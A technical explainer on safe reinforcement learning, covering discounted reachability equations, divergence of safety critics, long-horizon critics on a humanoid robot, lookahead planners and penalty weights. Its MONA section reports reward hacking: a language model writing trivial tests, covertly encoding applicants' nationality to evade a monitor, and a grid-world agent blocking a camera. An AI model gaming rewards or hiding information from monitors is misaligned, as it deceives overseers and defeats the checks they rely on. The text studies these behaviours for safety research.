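The undiscounted equation for the worst point, V_worst(s) = max{h(s), V_worst(s′)}, is not a contraction. If the robot is parked for good in a locked yard where h is always −2, the true worst point is −2, but the equation becomes V = max{−2, V}, which every number from −2 upwards satisfies. A critic that starts with a false alarm of +3 never corrects it, because each update replaces +3 with +3. Two critics that start at +3 and +5 never get closer together. The undiscounted equation for the probability of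 a violation has the same problem in a task that never ends, because in the yard it reduces to Q = Q.

Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, restored the contraction by adding a discount. With higher values meaning more harm, and for a given policy, their equation is

V_worst(s) = (1 − γ) × h(s) + γ × max{h(s), V_worst(s′)}

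The terms in h(s) outside the maximum cancel, as the costs did. Inside the maximum, replacing one prediction with another changes the result by at most the difference between them, and multiplying by γ then shrinks that difference. In the locked yard, a false alarm of +3 becomes 0.1 × (−2) + 0.9 × 3 = 2.5 after one update and 2.05 after two. It falls below 0 on the ninth update and continues towards −2.

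Fisac and colleagues checked values learned in this way against exact and numerical solutions, then learned safe sets and policies for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables. Grid methods handle about five state variables, according to *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2021).

The discounted equation only approximates the worst point, so designers usually raise γ towards 1 during training. This weakens the contraction. A disagreement between two estimates is guaranteed to halve within 7 rounds at γ = 0.9, but only within 69 rounds at γ = 0.99. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) object in *λ-Reachability* that one parameter controls both how stable the training is and how accurate its answer can be.

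Researchers also disagree about whether the discount is well justified. Hsu and colleagues interpret γ as the probability that the episode continues. With probability 1 − γ it ends at once, and only the present harm counts. *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects that the 2019 method adds the discount ad hoc. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) develops an alternative intended to keep both the contraction and the original meaning of reachability. An earlier survey, *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), describes another discounted equation that contracts more strongly and so can converge faster.

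A contraction for one fixed policy does not guarantee that learning settles while the policy is changing. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, use the 2019 equation to estimate the safety of a policy that is still learning its task. They prove the contraction for any fixed policy, even when an adversary disturbs the system. But a tiny change in the task values can change which action the policy selects, making the safety value jump. Their method therefore updates the safety estimate on a faster schedule than the values that determine the policy, so that the estimate can keep up with policy changes. In simulated control tasks, the trained policies had almost no violations.

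Convergence proofs of this kind mostly apply to estimates stored in a table, with a separate entry for each state and action. Hsu and colleagues proved convergence for a table in tasks where a system must reach a target without violating a constraint, then tested neural networks on similar tasks. They measured the rate of false successes, in which the network predicted that the system would reach the target safely but the learned policy failed. The rate was 6.6% for a simulated car that could turn sharply, 7.9% for one that could not, and 20% for a simulated lunar lander, which has six state variables. The same contraction property held in all these tests, but it did not prevent the networks from making dangerous errors.

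### When the updates diverge

When a network computes the estimates, they can settle on a wrong answer or, worse, grow without limit. Unlimited growth can happen when a method combines bootstrapping, off-policy data and function approximation, which means computing estimates from shared parameters instead of storing each one separately. Sutton and Barto call this combination the deadly triad.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) illustrates it with two states. The first always leads to the second, which always leads back to itself. There are no rewards, so the true value of both states is 0. The discount factor is 0.99. Suppose the model has a single parameter w and estimates the first state at w and the second at 2w. If w is 1, the target for the first state is 0.99 × 2 = 1.98. This is above its estimate of 1, so the update raises w. That raises the second state's estimate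 by twice as much, which moves the target further above the first state's estimate.

Updates in the second state push w down only weakly, because the estimate there is 2 and the target is 1.98. Weighted by how strongly w affects each estimate, the upward push is 0.98 and the downward push is 0.04. If the training data contain both states equally often, w therefore grows forever, even though w = 0 would be exactly right. An agent that learned from its own long runs would spend almost every step in the second state, so the small downward pushes would together outweigh the upward ones. If each state had its own table entry, updating the first state's estimate would not change the second's.

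Leemon Baird published a well-known example of this kind in 1995, with five outer states that all lead to one inner state. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) contrasts it with TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that also combined bootstrapping with function approximation. TD-Gammon trained on games played by the policy it was evaluating, and its learning did not diverge.

Safety critics often have all three ingredients, since they are usually neural networks and violations are so rare that data from older policies has to be reused. Limiting the critic's output to between 0 and 1 stops it from growing without bound, but the critic can still give a safe state an estimated harm near 1. Deep Q-learning, which trains a network to estimate action values, also has all three ingredients. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), target networks and the reuse of stored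 experience made it stable enough in practice without removing the underlying problem.

Zhang, Yao and Whiteson (2021) proved in *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* that a modified target network and a penalty on large parameters make several otherwise divergent algorithms converge. Their proofs cover linear models, not deep networks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018) points out that each part of the triad is a matter of degree, so a designer can weaken bootstrapping by using multi-step targets. De Asis (2024) avoids the instability by predicting over a fixed number of steps. A four-step prediction is trained on a three-step prediction, which is trained on a two-step one, so no prediction feeds back into itself.

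Divergence still occurs in current experiments. Abraham and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to cross a maze in which every step earned −1 or 0, so no correct value could be above 0. With one-step targets and a target network, the average estimate rose above 0 in 14 of 15 training runs and reached magnitudes over 900.

### Looking further ahead on a humanoid robot

Chen and colleagues tested much longer targets on the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot whose fall can become unavoidable many control steps before it hits the ground. They trained a policy to walk, then kept it fixed and learned its worst-point value, so their critic estimates policy-conditioned harm. In two of the three tasks, the robot walked on flat or rough ground, and h rose above 0 when its base dropped below 0.2 metres or its body tilted more than 45 degrees. The third task added 50-gram balls that flew at the robot,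 and a hit also counted as a violation. They collected training data from 2,048 simulated robots, with random disturbances that pushed the robots towards danger.

For each training example, the method draws a random number of steps, n. A horizon parameter (the λ in the method's name, unrelated to the penalty weight) gives the probability of continuing for one more step. The average n is 100 when the horizon parameter is 0.99, 20 when it is 0.95, 2 when it is 0.5 and 1 when it is 0. The target is the largest harm in that stretch of the run:

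y = max{h_t, h_{t+1}, …, h_{t+n−1}, b}

With probability δⁿ, b is the critic's prediction for the state at the end of the stretch. Otherwise b is a number lower than any possible harm, so only observed harm counts. Because δ is slightly below 1, the critic relies on its own prediction less often as the stretch gets longer.

Ignoring predictions some of the time makes the equation a contraction without discounting h. Each round multiplies the distance between two sets of estimates by at most the average of δⁿ. With δ and the horizon parameter both at 0.99, that average is about 0.5, so the distance falls by at least about half per round. The discounted equation with γ at 0.99 guarantees a reduction of only 1%. Designers can also raise the horizon parameter towards 1 for accuracy while keeping δ below 1 for stability, which answers the objection to relying on γ for both.

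When the horizon parameter is below 1, however, the solution can err in the dangerous direction, by underestimating harm. Chen and colleagues prove that the exact solution can fall below the harm at the true worst point but never exceed it. Two of their practical choices also favour low estimates. They start the critic below the lowest possible harm, so that there are initially no overestimates for the maximum to spread from state to state. They also train two networks and use the lower prediction in the target, which limits overestimates but risks missing real harm.

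One of their measures is early-warning recall. If a run starts at step 0 and the robot falls at step 100, a critic that first predicts a violation at step 20 has given warning for 80 of the 100 steps and scores 80%. Another measure, the miss rate, is the share of states that the critic rates as safe even though a violation occurs then or later. The table gives recall, then the miss rate. The one-step method uses the discounted equation, with γ rising from 0.9 to 0.99. The last column shows a critic trained directly on the outcomes of whole runs, which are often unavailable outside controlled tests.

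| Setting | Horizon parameter 0.99 | Horizon parameter 0.5 | Discounted one-step | Whole-run outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, flat ground | 99.98% / 0.21% | 56.52% / 31.91% | 22.05% / 49.31% | 99.99% / 0.09% |
| Simulation, rough ground | 97.92% / 6.49% | 52.40% / 45.45% | 21.94% / 59.68% | 99.35% / 2.71% |
| Simulation, thrown balls | 99.40% / 6.12% | 44.80% / 48.02% | 22.61% / 60.47% | 99.72% / 2.05% |
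| Real robot, flat ground | 80.91% / 20.31% | 84.26% / 18.77% | 62.07% / 45.21% | 84.42% / 19.92% |
| Real robot, thrown balls | 73.59% / 30.54% | 48.78% / 48.35% | 13.52% / 72.20% | 79.63% / 23.21% |

On simulated flat ground, the one-step critic missed about half of the dangerous states, while the long-horizon critic missed about one in 500. A critic trained with a horizon parameter of 0, which gives a one-step target without a discount, did almost as badly as the discounted method, with a recall of 26.39% and a miss rate of 47.42%. The improvement therefore came from looking further ahead, not from dropping the discount. This result is consistent with the slow spread of risk on the delivery robot's route, since the simulated critics had only 2,000 training updates and falls often began many steps earlier.

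A critic that predicted a violation in every state would also score 100% for recall and miss no violations, because neither measure counts false alarms. False alarms do increase the mean squared error of the predicted worst point. On simulated flat ground, this error was 0.09 for the long-horizon critic and 1.04 for the one-step critic, so the long-horizon critic's better warnings did not come from constant alarms. The researchers also assumed that any run that ended safely would have stayed safe forever, which may not always be true.

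On the real robot, the advantage was smaller and the longest horizon was not always best. On flat ground, a horizon parameter of 0.5 had slightly higher recall and a lower miss rate than 0.99. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because they trained the critics in simulation, where the robot's future is fairly predictable from its present state. A critic trained on a long target learns to connect small details of the current state with a fall 100 steps later. Noisy sensors and differences between the real and simulated robots can break these connections. A critic trained on a short target relies more on signs of immediate trouble, such as a growing tilt, which carry over better to the real robot.

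The results with thrown balls support this explanation. The robot's own sensors were just as noisy in that test, but cameras tracked the ball along a smooth, predictable path, and the long horizon remained clearly better. The flat-ground comparison is less certain because recall varied more between runs than between the two settings. Chen and colleagues recommend matching the average horizon to how long failures usually take to develop.

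The comparison with one-step learning is also harder to interpret on the real robot, because the long-horizon critics in those tests had extra training terms that the one-step critic lacked, including one that used labels for safe and unsafe states. Some of the long-horizon critics' lead may come from these terms. Even the best critics missed about a fifth of the dangerous states on flat ground and almost a quarter with thrown balls.

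### Using recorded runs as bounds

Chen and colleagues could use long stretches of recorded experience because it came from the policy they were evaluating. An agent that is still improving learns largely from experience produced by its older policies, so targets that span many steps carry over those policies' mistakes. Abraham and colleagues' long-horizon Q-learning keeps the one-step target and uses the recorded run only to set bounds on the estimates.

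The method estimates the best achievable reward value, Q*_r. After taking an action, an agent can always copy the recorded actions for a while and act as well as possible from then on. Acting as well as possible immediately cannot be worse on average. Let G be the discounted reward that the run earned over n steps. Then

Q*_r(s_t, a_t) ≥ E[G + γⁿ × max over a′ of Q*_r(s_{t+n}, a′)]

Suppose the run earned 6 over five steps and reached a state whose best value, discounted back to the start, is 8. The first action must be worth at least 14. If the current estimate is 11, the method adds a penalty of (14 − 11)² = 9, which raises the estimate. If the estimate is 15, there is no penalty, because a better policy may well earn more than the recorded one. A five-step target would have lowered that estimate to 14. A similar penalty lowers a later estimate if it implies that the recorded actions could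 earn more than the best value of an earlier state.

In the maze, which can take thousands of steps to cross, one-step learning never succeeded on any of five tasks. Among the multi-step methods, four-step targets did best, with an average success rate of 38.4%. The rate fell to 6.1% with 64-step targets. Long-horizon Q-learning, using 64-step stretches, averaged 75.7%, with a range of 31.3% to 98.7% across tasks. Its estimates also stayed within the possible range. Across the main experiments, its extra calculations slowed each training update by 4.7% on average.

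The bounds hold only on average, but each penalty is calculated from a single recorded run. When outcomes are random, a lucky run can exceed a correct estimate and push it up, with no equal push down after an unlucky run. Abraham and colleagues prove that the average size of these false penalties stays limited no matter how long the stretch is. When they added random noise to the actions, their method still matched or beat one-step learning.

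Those experiments concerned reward, and applying the same bound to harm would need more care. For harm, it is an upper bound, so a lucky run lowers the estimate. The delivery robot gets through the shortcut unharmed on 70% of its trips. Each of those trips would pull the estimate towards 0, while a collision would trigger no penalty in the other direction. If the one-step target stayed at the correct 0.30 and this penalty had equal weight, the estimate would settle at about 0.18. Under the same assumptions, the estimate for an action with a true risk of 0.08 would settle at about 0.04, so the action would wrongly be allowed under the limit of 0.05.

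## How far ahead the estimate looks

Discounting makes repeated updates converge on one answer by giving less weight to outcomes further in the future. A designer may well prefer a reward now to the same reward later, but a collision four steps from now is as bad as a collision now, and discounting makes it count for less in the estimate.

### The effective horizon

An estimate with discount factor γ covers roughly the next 1/(1 − γ) steps. This number, the effective horizon, is 10 steps when γ is 0.9 and 100 steps when γ is 0.99. It equals the sum of the discount weights, 1 + γ + γ² + …, and also the average length of a run that has probability γ of continuing after each step. Rewards beyond the horizon still count. When γ is 0.9 and the reward is steady, about 65% of the discounted total comes from the first 10 steps and 35% from later steps.

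The horizon is measured in steps, so its length in seconds depends on how often the controller makes decisions. A controller that makes 10 decisions per second with γ at 0.99 looks about 10 seconds ahead. If engineers speed it up to 50 decisions per second and leave γ unchanged, it looks only 2 seconds ahead, less than the 2.5 seconds the car in the earlier example needs to brake from 20 metres per second. The engineers would have to raise γ to 0.998 to keep the 10-second horizon.

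### What discounting does to delayed harm

The delivery robot's shortcut leads to a collision with probability 0.30 after four steps. The safety critic discounts predicted harm by γ at each step, so even a perfectly trained critic outputs 0.30 × γ⁴. With γ at 0.9 this is 0.197, which is above the limit of 0.05, so the robot rejects the shortcut. With γ at 0.6 it is 0.039, and the shortcut passes. The decision changes at a γ of about 0.64, although the actual risk of collision is the same.

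Lowering the limit does not fix this. With γ at 0.9, a 5% risk four steps away has a discounted value of 0.033, so the designer could lower the limit to 0.033. But that would also exclude an action with a 4% risk of collision at the next step, whose discounted value is 0.036, even though the designer accepts risks of up to 5%. The discounted value depends on both how likely a harm is and how soon it comes, and no single limit can separate the two. Under the original limit of 0.05, an action that is certain to lead to a violation is still allowed if the violation is at least 29 steps away when γ is 0.9, or at least 299 steps away when γ is 0.99.

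The worst-point measure has the same problem. Suppose h is −0.5 for four steps and then +1 for good, whatever the robot does. The state is irrecoverable and its true worst point is +1. In the discounted reachability equation, each earlier step mixes in some of the present −0.5, so the value at the start is

−0.5 + 1.5 × γ⁴

This is about +0.48 when γ is 0.9 and about −0.31 when γ is 0.6. A negative value means safe, so the second critic classifies a state as safe even though a violation is unavoidable. Its value turns positive only two steps before the violation. A critic can miss a mild violation even one step beforehand. If h rises only to +0.05, a critic with γ at 0.9 gives 0.1 × (−0.5) + 0.9 × 0.05 = −0.005 at that step, which also counts as safe.

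These errors all understate the danger, because an exact discounted value never exceeds the true probability or the true worst point. Zhang and colleagues use a discounted worst-point value for their humanoid robot and treat a passing value as a practical estimate rather than a formal certificate. Their test can also require the value to be below 0 by a set margin. To catch the doomed state at γ = 0.6, that margin would have to be at least 0.31, and the robot would then reject permanently safe states that have less than that to spare.

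A designer who knows how long a violation can take to appear can choose γ accordingly. Honari, Ghafarian Tamizi and Najjaran (2024), in *Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, prove that in an irrecoverable state the discounted probability of failure is at least γⁿ, where n is the largest number of steps that can remain before the violation. A car that makes 10 decisions per second and needs 2.5 seconds to stop has an n of 25. The lowest possible value in an irrecoverable state is then about 0.07 when γ is 0.9 and 0.78 when it is 0.99, both above the limit of 0.05. But the bound applies only when a violation is certain. A 30% chance of a violation 25 steps away would have a value of about 0.02 at γ = 0.9, which is below the limit.

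Discounting also weakens penalties. In the method of Thomas and colleagues, harm enters the reward: after a violation the agent receives −C at every step for ever. An unsafe action can earn the maximum reward, r_max, for n steps before the penalties begin, while a safe action earns at least the minimum, r_min, for ever. For the safe action to be worth more in every case, the penalty has to satisfy

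C > (r_max − r_min) / γⁿ − r_max

If rewards run from 0 to 1 and n is 10, C must exceed about 0.11 when γ is 0.99, 1.9 when it is 0.9 and 164 when it is 0.6.

### Raising the discount factor during training

A higher γ reduces the distortion but lets more error build up. The table shows both effects, using the earlier example in which every training target is 0.005 too low.

| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Shortcut's predicted harm (true value 0.30) | Worst point of the doomed state (true value +1) | Build-up of a bias of 0.005 |
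|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.039 | −0.31 | 0.0125 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.197 | +0.48 | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.288 | +0.94 | 0.5 |

Designers usually raise γ gradually, which limits how far errors spread while the critic's predictions are still poor. This schedule has a drawback for an agent that relies on the critic while it is still learning, because the critic labels more doomed states as safe early in training than it does later.

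A high final γ is not enough to produce early warnings either. Chen and colleagues tested a one-step critic whose γ had reached 0.99 by the end of training, but its warnings still came late, probably because information about falls had not had time to propagate back to earlier states.

### Simulating a few steps before using the estimate

An agent with a model of its surroundings can look ahead without waiting for information to travel back. A world model, as researchers call it, is a learned predictor of the next state and reward. The agent proposes many sequences of H actions, simulates each one in the model, adds up the predicted rewards and then adds the learned value of the state where the simulation ends:

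score = r₀ + γ r₁ + … + γᴴ⁻¹ r_{H−1} + γᴴ × V_r(s_H)

The agent takes only the first action of the best plan. At the next step, it observes the real state and plans again, which limits the damage from a poor simulation.

Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020) analysed this kind of lookahead with a learned model and a learned value in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*. Recent work such as *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (2025) still uses the same score. The terminal value lets a planner simulate fewer steps. In the experiments in *Learning from World Feedback* (2026), the default planner simulates 10 steps and a variant with a terminal value simulates 5.

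The best number of steps depends on whether the value estimate or the model is less accurate. Suppose the learned value of any state can be off by as much as 1. After H simulated steps, the score multiplies this error by γᴴ, so with γ at 0.9 the error contributes up to 0.90 after one step and up to 0.35 after ten.

The error caused by the model grows with H instead. Suppose the model puts up to 1% of the probability on the wrong next states at each step. The simulation continues from those states, so after t steps up to t% of the probability may be on wrong states. The reward predicted at step t can then be off by t% of the largest possible reward, and the terminal value by H% of the largest possible value. If rewards are at most 1 and values at most 10, the discounted errors total at most 0.09 for one simulated step and 0.59 for ten.

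In this example the total error is similar for the two lengths, at 0.99 for one step and 0.93 for ten. If the value estimate can be off by 2, the totals are 1.89 and 1.28, so the longer simulation is better. If instead the model is wrong by 3% per step, the totals are 1.17 and 2.11, and the shorter one is better. Sikchi and colleagues prove a bound on the reward lost by planning this way, and the bound includes both kinds of error. They expect lookahead to help most when data are scarce, because value estimates are then likely to be worse than the model.

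Without discounting, the model's errors build up as the estimate looks further ahead. *Online Planning with Lookahead Policies* (2019) bounds the resulting error in value over H steps at H(H − 1)/2 times the one-step error, which is 10 times for 5 steps, 45 times for 10 and 190 times for 20. In practice accuracy can fall faster because, as Thomas and colleagues point out, the model receives its own imperfect predictions as inputs, and these may differ from anything in its training data. Their method uses simulated runs to train the policy, not to plan at each decision. They wanted simulations longer than the time a violation can take to appear, but not so long that the errors became too large. They tried 5 and 10 steps and found 10 slightly better.

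The argument changes for harm if the designer avoids the distortions above by not discounting it, because γᴴ is then 1 and the critic's error enters the score at full size. Lookahead can still help, because the critic evaluates a later state, closer to the harm, where its estimate is often better. On the delivery robot's route, after two passes of learning, the estimate was still 0 for the shortcut but already 0.30 for the state two steps into the lane. A robot that simulated two steps would use the 0.30 and reject the shortcut.

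### Planners that look beyond their own simulation

The safe version of the planner by Sikchi and colleagues maximises reward using a terminal value, which extends the reward estimate beyond the simulation. But its limit on cost covers only the H simulated steps, so it doesn't count harm after that. As a precaution against errors in any one learned model, it uses the highest total cost across several.

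They tested it on a simulated radio-controlled car that had to drive round a circle of 1 metre radius without leaving a slightly larger one. It learned to drift safely. Planners without a terminal value did not learn to drift, because the reward for drifting comes only after their simulations end. A delivery robot that used a terminal value and simulated three steps would still take the shortcut, since its score would include the reward from the distant future and its total cost over those steps would be 0.

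*SafeDreamer* (2023) removes this asymmetry. Its planner scores each simulated plan with learned models of reward and cost and with a critic for each, then carries out the best plan that meets the cost limit. Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025), in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, extend the idea with separate discount factors for reward and cost. The cost score of a plan is

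c₀ + γ_c c₁ + … + γ_cᴴ⁻¹ c_{H−1} + γ_cᴴ × Q_h(s_H, a_H)

Their agent also has an ordinary trained policy, which it uses as a standard for judging plans. The planner looks for plans that do at least as well on both reward and cost as the policy's own plans do on average. Before acting, the agent uses the learned values at the current state to compare the plan's first action with the policy's action. It follows the plan only if the plan's action is at least as good on both reward and cost. This comparison needs no simulation, so errors that build up over a simulated run do not directly affect it. However, because the standard is relative, a dangerous plan can meet it if the policy's own behaviour is dangerous.

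Longer plans are also harder to find. Most planners of this kind generate action sequences at random, improve the promising ones and reject those that break the constraint. If each random action independently had a 90% chance of meeting the constraint, 35% of ten-step sequences would meet it at every step, but only 4% of thirty-step sequences would.

Younger (2026), in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, instead builds the constraint into the search. The planner starts from a sampled plan and repeatedly solves a simplified version of the problem around it. The reward objective includes a terminal value, while the safety rule lets the predicted distance to the nearest hazard, beyond a fixed buffer, shrink by at most 5% at each step. The robot must therefore approach more slowly as it gets closer. Distance does not include speed, so the rule protects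 a robot only if it can brake hard enough to keep obeying the rule after the plan ends.

On two simulated navigation tasks, this planner had fewer violations in the main comparison than two sampling planners that drew 128 times as many sequences in the same computing time, but the difference was not statistically significant. It also earned more reward, and that difference was significant for plans of 20 and 30 steps. It was much less safe when it started without a sampled plan.

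### Candidates that last several steps

Sometimes a candidate action is a sequence, such as a skill ("cross the square") or a chunk of motor commands that the robot carries out without deciding again. Its value has the same form as the lookahead score. For a candidate that lasts k steps, the agent sums the discounted rewards earned along the way and adds γᵏ times the value of the state where the candidate ends.

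The exponent matters when candidates differ in length. Suppose crossing the square takes 10 steps, earns 1 unit per step and ends in a state worth 10. With γ at 0.9, the rewards along the way come to 6.5 and the final state adds 0.9¹⁰ × 10 = 3.5, for a total of 10. An engineer who treated the skill as a single step would multiply the final state's value by 0.9 instead and get 15.5. Every long skill would then look better than the same behaviour split into smaller pieces.

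Let p be the probability of a violation while the candidate is running. Without discounting, the total predicted harm is p + (1 − p) × Q_h, where Q_h is the average predicted harm over the states in which the candidate can end safely. The robot has to record violations at every step, because a skill can pass through a forbidden zone and still end somewhere safe.

Long candidates speed up learning. If the shortcut is one four-step candidate, the collision happens within it, and the critic can learn the 0.30 directly from the outcomes of trips. But the robot does not reconsider until the candidate ends, so if a pedestrian steps out at the second step, only a check that runs inside the candidate can stop the robot in time.

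### Separate horizons for reward and harm

Reward and harm can have different discount factors in the constrained problem, and Latyshev and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Honari and colleagues all use a separate one for harm. The horizon for harm should match how long failures take to develop. The horizon for reward should depend on how long the task takes to produce reward and how much the designer trusts the reward signal.

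The most dangerous mismatch is a long horizon for reward and a short one for harm. With γ at 0.99 for reward and 0.6 for harm, the delivery robot counts the shortcut's benefits far into the future but discounts the collision so heavily that the harm estimate falls below the limit. The opposite arrangement works well in this example. If the robot counted only immediate rewards and did not discount harm, it would reject the shortcut, whose harm estimate would be 0.30, and choose the main road, which earns 3, over waiting, which earns 0.

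### The case for a short reward horizon

There is also a safety argument for shortening the reward horizon. Reward hacking means earning a high reward through behaviour that the designer would not want. A multi-step reward hack requires at least two steps, none of which is enough alone, so an overseer who examines each step may see nothing wrong. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, a training method that removes the incentive for such plans.

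The agent learns to maximise

immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer, who may be a person or another model, makes this judgement without seeing what the action actually leads to. Rewards from later steps play no part in training the current one, which is equivalent to setting γ to 0.

The formula closely resembles the Bellman equation, with approval in place of γ × V_r(s′). Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equalled the best achievable future reward, the method would find an optimal policy. If it equalled the future reward of an expert's policy, the agent would do at least as well as the expert. MONA therefore differs from ordinary reinforcement learning in where its foresight comes from. A learned reward value is raised by any strategy that has earned reward, even one that nobody understands,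 whereas the overseer approves only what they expect to be useful.

The MONA paper compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings, using the same reward signals for both. In one, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It was rewarded for correct tests, regardless of how much of the problem they covered. Ordinary training taught the model to write trivial tests that poor code could pass. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward, but its code did better on separate, thorough tests.

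In another setting, a language model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality and then decided from the rewritten text alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the correct answer perfectly, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary, describing the same finances more negatively for some applicants. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, its performance fell sharply, while the MONA model still scored about as well as is possible without using nationality.

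The third was a small grid world in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the run when it detects a box going in, so an agent that first blocks the camera can push in two boxes and collect the reward twice. Farquhar and colleagues varied the number of steps over which the agent optimised, and the agent became more likely to block the camera as that number grew. When they added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well.

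The protection depends on keeping outcomes out of the approval. In the loan setting, the researchers also tried basing the approval score on outcomes, by having a fixed copy of the model finish the task and scoring its decision, and the hidden use of nationality returned. By the same reasoning, an ordinary learned Q_r could not supply the approval, because it estimates outcomes.

### What the short horizon costs

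An agent trained with MONA gives up good strategies that its overseer cannot foresee. Farquhar and colleagues' example is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts at first took it for a mistake, so an overseer probably would not have approved it. The researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose reward hacks they thought developers could still detect and correct. The method also does not prevent hacks that take a single step, such as writing code that contains the expected answers to the tests.

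*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), a follow-up that used the grid world, suggests that good approval may be hard to produce. In the original data, ordinary training led to reward hacking in 91.5% of runs, while MONA with exact approval led to no reward hacking and to the intended behaviour in 99.9%. Heath replaced the exact approval with approval from learned classifiers. The best of the resulting agents never hacked the reward, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. As Heath acknowledges, this is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to cheat. The training runs were also very short, at most 3,072 steps compared with about a million in the original work.

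Intermediate horizons are possible. Farquhar and colleagues describe a version that counts rewards only for a fixed number of steps, whereas a discount factor of 0.9 still gives a weight of 12% to a reward 20 steps away. Looking further ahead is not always better. In a small decision problem they construct, an agent that optimises one step ahead earns 91 in total, while an agent that optimises two steps ahead earns −91. This can happen when the horizon is long enough to include a gain but too short to include the loss that follows it.

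None of these experiments included a separate estimate of harm, so they don't show how a short reward horizon would interact with a long harm horizon. One foreseeable difficulty is that an agent trained to keep recorded harm low over many steps can gain by interfering with whatever records the harm, for example by blocking a camera. A safety critic that only rejects actions, and is not used as a training target for the policy, creates less incentive to interfere.

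## Combining reward and predicted harm in one score

One common rule for choosing among candidate actions combines each action's estimated reward value and predicted harm into a single score. The agent then takes the action with the highest score.

### Reward minus the price of harm

The usual score subtracts predicted harm from the reward value, after multiplying the harm by a penalty weight λ:

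score(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × V_r(s′) − λ × Q_h(s, a)

The first two terms, the immediate reward and the discounted value of the next state, make up Q_r. The weight λ converts harm into units of reward. If Q_h is the probability of a collision and λ is 5, a guaranteed collision lowers the score by 5 units of reward.

The delivery robot's reward values are 14 for the shortcut, 12 for the main road and 9 for waiting. With harm discounted by 0.9 per step, its predicted harm is 0.197 for the shortcut and 0.013 for the main road.

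| Penalty weight λ | Shortcut | Main road | Wait | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.0 | 12.0 | 9.0 | Shortcut |
| 5 | 13.0 | 11.9 | 9.0 | Shortcut |
| 20 | 10.1 | 11.7 | 9.0 | Main road |
| 300 | −45.0 | 8.1 | 9.0 | Wait |

At λ = 5 the robot still takes the shortcut, which scores 13.0 against 11.9 for the main road. The shortcut has 2 more units of reward than the main road and 0.184 more predicted harm, so the robot takes the main road only when λ exceeds 2 / 0.184, or about 10.9. Compared with the main road, waiting gives up 3 units of reward to avoid 0.013 of predicted harm, so the robot waits only when λ is above about 229. With a critic that does not discount harm, these thresholds would be about 7.1 and 150, so a weight that works with one critic can be wrong for another.

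The main argument for a single score is that it makes the trade-off explicit. A designer who sets λ to 20 treats a rise of 0.1 in predicted harm as equal to a loss of 2 units of reward, and colleagues can see the figure and dispute it. The score also ranks every option, so the agent has a best choice even when all the options are risky, whereas a rule that only rejects actions above a limit on predicted harm may leave it with no permitted action.

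Bista applies such a score to a drone that provides network coverage in a crowded area, with λ at 4. The example measures each action's reward and delay relative to the drone's average action in that state, which does not affect the ranking. Flying to the busiest spot at high power gains 5.2 in reward but adds 1.4 in delay, for a score of 5.2 − 4 × 1.4 = −0.4. Hovering scores 2.8 − 4 × 0.2 = 2.0, and flying to the charger scores 0.7 + 4 × 0.5 = 2.7. Although the charger scores highest, Bista selects hovering and keeps the charger as a fallback, so the choice involves a judgement that the formula leaves out.

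Some good options can never get the highest additive score, whatever the weight λ. Suppose the robot could also take a side street with a reward value of 12.3 and a predicted harm of 0.045. If predicted harm is limited to 0.05, the side street is the best choice because it stays within the limit and has a higher reward value than the main road. But it outscores the main road only if λ is below about 9.4 and the shortcut only if λ is above about 11.2, so no weight would make the robot choose it.

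### Setting the weight by repeated adjustment

Designers rarely know the right λ in advance. The Lagrangian method, also known as the primal-dual method, learns it along with the policy. Let J_r and J_h be the policy's expected total reward and harm, and let d be the limit on harm. The method works with the quantity

L = J_r − λ × (J_h − d)

Training alternates between two steps. One changes the policy to increase L, and the other changes the weight according to how far the measured harm is from the limit:

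λ ← max{0, λ + η × (J_h − d)}

The step size η controls how fast the weight λ changes. The weight rises while harm is above the limit and falls while harm is below it, so Bista describes λ as a learned price.

Suppose the delivery robot makes many trips in each round of training. After each round, its engineers measure the share of trips that end in a collision and update λ, with η at 10 and a collision limit of 0.05. A round of shortcuts has a collision rate of 0.30, so λ rises by 10 × (0.30 − 0.05) = 2.5. A round on the main road has a rate of 0.02, so λ falls by 10 × (0.05 − 0.02) = 0.3. Starting from 0, λ reaches 12.5 after five rounds of shortcuts, and the robot switches to the main road. Six rounds later, λ has fallen to 10.7, just under the threshold of 10.9, and the robot takes the shortcut again. From then on, it spends eight or nine rounds on the main road for every round of shortcuts.

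Over many rounds the collision rate averages 0.05, exactly the limit. The robot takes the shortcut on roughly one trip in nine, the same mixture that was optimal under an average limit in the constrained Markov decision process. No fixed weight would produce this mixture, because the robot would always take the shortcut at weights below 10.9 and never at weights above it.

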